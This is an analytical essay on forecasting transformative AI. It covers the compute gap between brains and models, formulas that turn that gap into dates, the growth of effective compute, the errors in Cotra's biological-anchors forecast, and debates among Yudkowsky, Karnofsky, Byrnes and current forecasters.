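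A single ratio can't measure the gap when abilities are so uneven. For a task on which a model matches people, its training compute is an upper bound on what the task requires, and probably a loose one, because the model learned many other things in the same run. If 500 lifetimes of compute produce the expertise of 500 different specialists, that is one lifetime of compute per specialist. For a task on which the model fails, we learn only that this amount of compute, with this training data, wasn't enough. More compute might help, or the model may have had too little practice at the task, as is likely with transcribing music.

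The mathematical results are strong evidence against a difference in kind in proving theorems, but almost no evidence about cooking. They are also compatible with great inefficiency, since a method that wastes 99.9 percent of its training compute can still prove a theorem if the developer can pay for enough compute. A critic could still find a difference in kind in physical skill, judgement or long open-ended projects. In each of these, either scores have risen or feedback is scarce, as we would expect if the gap were one of degree. A gap of degree is therefore the better guess, but the evidence is thin, particularly for judgement.

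### Deriving general relativity from what people knew in 1911

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, has proposed a test for the ability Mordecki thinks is missing. Developers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The Free Press Journal described the proposal in *It's Soon* (2026).

The date is well chosen, because most of what Einstein needed for general relativity already existed. He had realised in 1907 that a person in free fall doesn't feel gravity. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory could explain. Bernhard Riemann had described curved spaces in 1854, and Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita had published the necessary calculus by 1901. But nobody had put these together, and in 1911 Einstein calculated that the Sun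 would bend starlight by only half the correct amount.

Success would be hard to dismiss as memorisation, provided that nothing written later had leaked into the training text. This is hard to ensure, because old books can have modern introductions and libraries misdate documents. The experimenters also know the answer, and could give away much of the discovery by prompting the model to think about gravity as geometry or by picking out the one promising theory from a thousand attempts.

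A failure would be harder to interpret. Suppose curators could assemble 600 billion tokens of text from before the cutoff. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a network of 30 billion parameters. Training it once would take about 10²³ FLOP, a five-thousandth of Grok 4's total. Such a model would be weaker than GPT-3 in some respects, so its failure would be due more to the shortage of old text than to any limit of deep learning. Training on the same text several times and adding machine-generated mathematics could make up for some of the shortage, if the test's rules allowed it.

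A fair test would also have to give the model comparable thinking time, which a few hours of prompting wouldn't do. At our central figure, a single brain performs about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP over the eight years from 1907 to 1915, enough compute for a simple trillion-parameter model to generate more than 100 billion tokens. Nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed the test, so a model that failed it could still match people at almost everything.

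Researchers could learn more by repeating the test with many discoveries and cutoff dates, including minor advances that several people made independently. They could then compare how often models and scientists succeed, and check whether the models' success rate rises with compute. They could also ask current models for new theories about questions that experiments haven't yet settled, since neither the training data nor the experimenters can supply the answer.

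## Turning the requirement into dates

Effective compute tends to grow by a similar multiple each year, so we can convert a gap in compute into a delay:

Delay in years = log(gap) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)

The gap is the compute that training requires divided by the largest amount anyone has used so far, with both measured against the same year's algorithms. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a gap of 1,000 takes three years to close.

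| Gap | What could cause it | Delay at 3.6 times a year | Delay at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | A network that must be 10 times larger | 3.2 years | 1.7 years |
| 1,000 | 1,000 times as much data, or a horizon 1,000 times as long | 5.4 years | 2.9 years |
| 250,000 | A network that must be 1,000 times larger | 9.7 years | 5.2 years |

The largest gap in the table is about 4,000 times the smallest, but it adds only 6.5 years at the slower rate and 3.5 at the faster one. People who disagree widely about the brain can therefore give similar dates, and we will learn little about the size of the gap from the date when transformative AI arrives.

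### How fast effective compute is growing

Cotra's forecast implied the slower rate, 3.6 times a year, for its early years. The faster rate is Epoch AI's estimate of what happened, as Alexander reported it in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* Each year, physical compute grew 3.6-fold, which matches Cotra's total only by coincidence, and algorithms became three times as efficient.

Both parts of the faster rate are uncertain. Epoch AI's newer estimate is that the physical compute of frontier language models grows fivefold a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses 4.5-fold, but mentions a 90 percent interval of 1.5 to 11.8 for 2022 to 2024. The interval is wide because companies rarely publish the size of their training runs.

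*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of how fast algorithms improve. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the gain was fourfold, and Gundlach and colleagues put it at about threefold. Patel and Han measured a 44-fold gain in small models over six years, which is only 1.9-fold a year. Anthropic has informally estimated that improvements made after pretraining, such as better use of tools, contribute a further threefold gain each year. MacAskill and Moorhouse combine that with the other trends to get growth of more than 30-fold.

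The choice of growth rate doesn't matter much for a moderate gap. If compute grows fivefold a year, a thousandfold gap takes 3.1 years to close with algorithms improving 1.9-fold a year and 2.6 years with algorithms improving threefold. At 30-fold growth a year overall, it takes 2 years. The fast fall in OpenAI's loss during 2026 might mean the rate is even higher, but it would be a poor basis for a forecast if it was a one-time catch-up, as gw suspects.

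### What happens if spending or chip supply slows

Spending was still rising quickly in late 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending has grown about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's has grown threefold. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so training runs don't necessarily grow at the same rate.

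The world's supply of AI compute grew more slowly, by a factor of 2.6 in a year. The leading companies have outpaced it because others own most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI expects this to end within a few years, as the top companies take a much larger share. If a company held a tenth of all AI compute and expanded fivefold a year while the total expanded 2.6-fold, it would own all the AI compute in the world after three and a half years. Its growth would therefore have to slow before then.

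Even 2.6-fold growth will be hard to sustain. If chips deliver 49 percent more performance per dollar each year, spending must rise about 1.7-fold a year for supply to grow 2.6-fold. Investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Four more years of that growth would take it past $9 trillion a year, almost a tenth of the world's output.

| What keeps growing | Effective compute per year | Gap of 63 | Gap of 1,000 | Gap of 250,000 |
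|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute 5×, algorithms 3× | 15× | 1.5 years | 2.6 years | 4.6 years |
| Training compute only as fast as world supply (2.6×), algorithms 3× | 7.8× | 2.0 years | 3.4 years | 6.1 years |
| Flat budgets: better chips (1.49×), algorithms 3× | 4.5× | 2.8 years | 4.6 years | 8.3 years |
| Flat budgets, algorithms 1.3× | 1.9× | 6.3 years | 10.4 years | 18.8 years |
| Better chips alone | 1.5× | 10.4 years | 17.3 years | 31.2 years |

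If budgets stopped growing, we should probably expect something between the third row and the last. Progress on algorithms would probably slow too, because researchers need compute to test new ones and some of the measured gains appear only in larger training runs. Patel and Han add that there is no second internet to train on, so the gains from better data could stall if machine-generated text turns out to be a poor substitute. They say they have no particular reason to expect this.

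Reinforcement learning faces a similar limit. A company can increase the compute it uses for reinforcement learning much faster than its total compute, but only until reinforcement learning takes up a large share of its chips. After that, the two can only grow at the same rate. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning in early 2025 that they couldn't keep scaling reinforcement learning as fast as they had been.

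A slowdown matters most for large gaps. Growth of 10.7-fold a year closes a 13,000-fold gap in four years. If growth then fell to 4.5-fold a year because budgets had stopped rising, closing a 250,000-fold gap would take six years in total instead of 5.2. If it fell to 1.9-fold, closing that gap would take more than eight years.

Developers could also slow down deliberately, and that delay couldn't be predicted from trends in chips or algorithms. Pachocki has proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss, and promise not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan has said Anthropic is eager to work on shared measures of this kind.

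### Why Cotra's date was too late

Cotra's 2020 report is the best test of this method, because its forecast was detailed and enough time has passed to check the parts. The report put the chance of transformative AI at 10 percent by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100, according to Alexander's 2022 review for Astral Codex Ten. By 2022 Cotra had moved the median to about 2040.

The review also gives Cotra's main inputs. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, and she expected the price of compute to halve every two and a half years. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025 and spending to double every two years after that. She assumed better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, roughly a 1.3-fold gain each year.

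We can use these inputs to calculate when the median requirement, 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 methods, would become affordable. The first column of numbers uses Cotra's assumptions. The second changes only the rate of algorithmic progress, and the third also assumes that physical compute keeps growing 3.6-fold a year after 2025.

| | Cotra's inputs | Algorithms 3× a year | Algorithms 3×, compute 3.6× |
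|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run in 2025 | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Gain from algorithms, 2020 to 2025 | 4 times | 243 times | 243 times |
| Gap remaining in 2025 | 19 million | 310,000 | 310,000 |
| Growth in effective compute after 2025 | 2.5× a year | 5.6× a year | 10.7× a year |
| Year the gap closes | 2044 | 2032 | 2030 |

With Cotra's own inputs, this simple calculation gives 2044 instead of the full forecast's 2052, mostly because it uses a single requirement. The full forecast also spread its probability over much higher requirements, and it gave no date for the 10 percent of probability beyond the evolution anchor.

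Cotra's inputs for physical compute were very accurate. They imply that the largest training run in 2025 would be only slightly smaller than Grok 4's actual run that year. Most of the error came from the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. In this calculation, changing that rate brings the date forward by 12 years, and changing the growth in compute after 2025 brings it forward by another two.

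Cotra based the rate mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of image-recognition programs. They found that the compute needed to match a 2012 program had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could directly improve performance on an image benchmark but not on a task that no machine could yet do. Alexander argues that Cotra should have assumed faster progress instead, because researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for image recognition, while frontier models still had a lot of room to improve.

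Cotra had warned that this was the part of the model she had spent the least time on. The blogger Nostalgebraist cited that warning in an early critique, but mainly to support a different complaint, that the forecast depended on computer chips continuing to improve. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in 2022 that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected. He also thought the forecast was overconfident because it used single values rather than ranges for the rates of progress in chips and algorithms.

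It was easy to miss how much this input mattered. When Alexander tried his own assumptions in 2022, he changed the weights on the anchors, the spending limit, economic growth, the price trend and the rate of algorithmic progress all at once. Some of these changes made the forecast date earlier and others made it later, so they partly cancelled out. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, which made the forecast look robust.

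### What the error says about the size of the gap

The growth rate was certainly wrong, but correcting it doesn't confirm Alexander's conclusion that it was the only error and the anchors were about right. Nobody has yet trained a transformative model, so nobody has measured how much compute one takes. With effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year, a thousandfold error in the requirement would move the date by less than three years, so a forecast of 2030 would look reasonable even if the anchors were that far off.

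Later work on Tom Davidson's model shows how easily the two get mixed up. Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, published the model in 2023 as an extension of Cotra's. In it, AI does a growing share of the research that improves chips and algorithms, so progress speeds up before AI can do everything. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, this moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's growth figures into the model and got a date of about 2030.

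In the interactive version of the model, the new growth figures alone moved the date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. The update also cut the training requirement from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³² (both with 2022 algorithms), based on a rough estimate that AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5 percent of the tasks in AI research. That cut alone moved the date to 2032. The 2030 forecast therefore depends on both faster growth and a training requirement 5,000 times smaller.

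With algorithms improving threefold each year, a network trained in 2025 needed about 1/243 of the compute that 2020 methods would have needed for the same result. Much of the gap that Cotra estimated therefore came from the methods of the time, and researchers removed it within five years. That is hard to reconcile with a large, permanent handicap for deep learning, at least on the tasks researchers measured.

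The horizon remains the largest uncertainty in the requirement. With a horizon of 32 seconds, the 3-trillion-parameter network we considered earlier would take 16 times Grok 4's compute to train, which would be reached in 1.2 years if compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year. With a horizon of a year, it would take 16 million times Grok 4's compute, which would be reached in seven years. Whether a model must learn from feedback within seconds or within a year therefore changes the date by about six years.

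### How the dates depend on the kind of gap

If the multiple is 1,000 for every ability and effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, AI reaches each human skill 2.9 years later than it would with a method as efficient as the brain's. A forecaster could measure this delay on skills AI already has and apply the same delay to skills AI lacks.

If the multiple grows with difficulty, the hardest abilities arrive last. Suppose a network needs 10 times the brain's compute to learn jobs that last a day, 1,000 times for jobs that last a month and 100,000 times for jobs that last years. The delays would be 1, 2.9 and 4.9 years. If budgets stay flat and growth falls to 4.5-fold a year, they become 1.5, 4.6 and 7.7 years. Someone who measured the delay on day-long jobs and applied it to the longest ones would predict those about four years too early at the faster rate and six years too early at the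 slower one.

Davidson's model includes some of this unevenness. In his central estimates, going from AI that can do 1 percent of economically valuable tasks to AI that can do 20 percent takes two more orders of magnitude of effective compute, and going from 20 percent to all of them takes another four. At 10.7-fold growth a year, those stages would last about two and four years. They would be shorter if AI sped up its own development in the meantime, which is the main effect the model was built to study.

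Exponential growth in compute can keep up with a requirement that rises tenfold with each step, but only until money or energy runs out. The thirty-step plan that needed 10³⁰ times the compute would take 29 years if compute grew 10.7-fold a year, and the growth would stop long before then.

If the difference is one of kind, the delay depends on the chance of discovering the missing method each year. At 5 percent a year, there is an even chance of finding it within about 13.5 years, whatever happens to the price of chips. At 2 percent, it takes about 34 years to reach an even chance. We can't infer the yearly chance from the record of compute, and AI that helps with research could raise it.

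Carl Shulman, a researcher who has advised Open Philanthropy, thinks compute and discovery are more closely linked than this. Alexander summarised his view as "once the compute is ready, the paradigm will appear". On this view, researchers invent new methods when they have enough computing power to try them out, and many ideas look useless until then. Deep learning fits this pattern, because much of the theory existed decades before computers could train large networks. If Shulman is right, trends in compute help us estimate when discoveries will come, but we can check the link only for methods that somebody eventually found.

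### Whether brain-based numbers can date anything

Besides doubting that the brain's compute was relevant, Yudkowsky criticized the step of turning a compute requirement into a date in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He expected the makers of advanced AI to use a method that nobody had yet thought of, or at least one that Cotra's model didn't describe. It would use computation differently, rather than being a more efficient version of 2020's methods applied to a 300-trillion-parameter network.

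Yudkowsky checked the idea of steady algorithmic progress against past results. If better algorithms halve the required compute every two to three years, methods from before 2017 should have been able to match GPT-2 with about twice the compute. Methods from 2006 should have been able to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the compute of DeepMind's AlphaGo. He thought both conclusions were plainly false, because some new methods do things that older ones couldn't do with any realistic amount of compute.

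The researcher Mark Xu replied that each method has a range in which extra compute helps, and that beyond it the returns fall steeply. A new method may save only a modest amount of compute inside the old method's range, and may matter mainly because it keeps improving beyond that range. Patel and Han similarly say that model designs since 2019 mattered less for their efficiency than for making very large training runs possible. So a small measured gain can be consistent with a large practical difference. But this also supports part of Yudkowsky's point, since nobody would have predicted what the new method could do from an efficiency multiplier measured inside the old range.

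Yudkowsky then argued that Cotra's date was probably too late. He expected new methods to make AI learn less like evolution, which finds improvements by blind chance, and more like a child's brain, which gets as much as it can from every experience. AI would then need less compute. He also cited a half-joking rule, named after the writer Charles Platt, that forecasts always put strong AI about thirty years away, as Cotra's median of 32 years did.

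Holden Karnofsky replied that a dramatically new approach was possible, but that nobody should confidently expect one to be dominant by 2040, because deep learning had produced most of the breakthroughs for nearly a decade. In a separate essay, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepted many of the criticisms of Cotra's method. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build transformative AI through a single enormous run of trial and error, and agreed that compute was probably not the only obstacle. Unlike a climate model, which tries to include every major influence on temperature, Cotra's model leaves out known factors that will almost certainly matter, so he didn't expect it to find the most likely year for transformative AI.

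On Cotra's projections, by 2060 somebody could afford to train networks ten times the size of a brain on tasks with very long horizons, and researchers would have had 40 years to solve the other problems. Karnofsky said he would be mildly surprised if transformative AI hadn't arrived by then, and put the chance that it would at 50 percent. He put the chance at two in three by 2100, when re-running evolution might be affordable. He put the chance by 2036 at no less than 10 percent, and had little sympathy for estimates above 50 percent.

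The bound on late dates is the stronger part of this argument. If a certain amount of compute is enough for an existing method, a better method can only bring the date forward. The same reasoning doesn't rule out early dates, and Karnofsky acknowledged that a breakthrough inspired by neuroscience could make the large training runs unnecessary. His ceiling of 50 percent for 2036 relied on judgements about horizons, training data and how soon a new method might appear. That ceiling now looks too low, because AI already does work that he expected to need much more compute or time.

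Yudkowsky's argument has a mixed record too. He was right that Cotra's date was too late. Alexander describes Yudkowsky as reasoning that either deep learning would succeed quickly or somebody would find something better before the 2050s. So far the first has happened. Alexander counts only one sharp change in the trends since 2020, which came when models began to reason at length before answering, and he doesn't think it was the kind of new method Yudkowsky had in mind.

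### Byrnes and the brain-like algorithm

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, expects the new method to come from the brain. He wrote *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* and developed the position further in the 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 1*. Byrnes thinks language models will stall before they reach superintelligence. He also thinks the brain's cortex runs a fairly simple and very powerful learning algorithm, and that researchers will eventually work out something like it that needs far less compute than today's largest models.

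If the brain's computing power matches our central estimate, a program as efficient as the brain could run at human speed on a single advanced AI chip. Ten thousand such chips could do 32 years of the brain's computation in just over a day. Training might take much longer in practice, because a program that builds each lesson on earlier ones can't learn them all in parallel.

On this view, the necessary hardware has existed for years, so the delay formula does not apply. The arrival could also be abrupt. A new algorithm might look unimpressive while researchers were still fixing its flaws, then improve very quickly once it worked, because there would already be enough chips to run many copies. Byrnes guessed that going from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take no more than 30 person-years of research, which a company could do in a few months.

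The history of deep learning gives some reason to doubt this. Most of the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested were small, and researchers took six years after DQN to match people's speed at learning Atari games. New methods usually start weak and improve as people tune them. Byrnes can answer that these were all changes within one approach, and that evolution's design may be much further ahead than any of them. Nobody can refute that without knowing the algorithm. His claim about language models stalling is easier to check. Their mathematical results and longer projects in 2026 count against it, though they haven't yet done everything he expects them to fail at.

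### Current forecasts

*'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis expects artificial general intelligence within two to three years, or by about 2029. He means a system with human-level ability across a broad range of cognitive tasks. Shane Legg, another co-founder of DeepMind, gave a provisional 65 percent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, November 2026). Legg's term means an AI that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people typically can. This is an easier target than the one Cotra forecasts, an effect on the world comparable to the Industrial Revolution, so neither forecast is directly comparable with hers.

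Forecasters outside the companies have tended to predict somewhat later dates. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR published an eight-parameter model, listed in METR's *Notes*, that predicts AI will do 99 percent of AI research and development in about 2032. Alexander wrote that month that most current estimates ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

Hassabis and Legg's company benefits when people believe AI is close, but recent experience doesn't support dismissing them for that reason. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Todd found that company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic,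 and that things they expected in six months generally took six to 18.

If the same correction applied to Hassabis's two to three years, AGI would arrive between 2028 and 2035. But 18 months is a short test, and forecasters who are right about the next model's benchmark scores may be wrong about when AI can do everything. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees.

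People who expect the present approach to stall mostly give later dates or none. In a response to Davidson's model, Trent Kannegieter wrote that AI was a major breakthrough or two away from needing much less data and compute. He named robotics and specialised knowledge as fields where good data is scarce. He argued that anyone who thinks larger versions of existing models won't be enough should expect to need more than compute. Gary Marcus has bet against AGI arriving by the end of 2029, and Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton both expect a different kind of system to reach AGI first.

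Ilya Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that existing methods would improve somewhat further and then stall. He still expected a system that learns as well as a person within five to 20 years. The late end of that range, 2045, is seven years earlier than the median date Cotra published in 2020.
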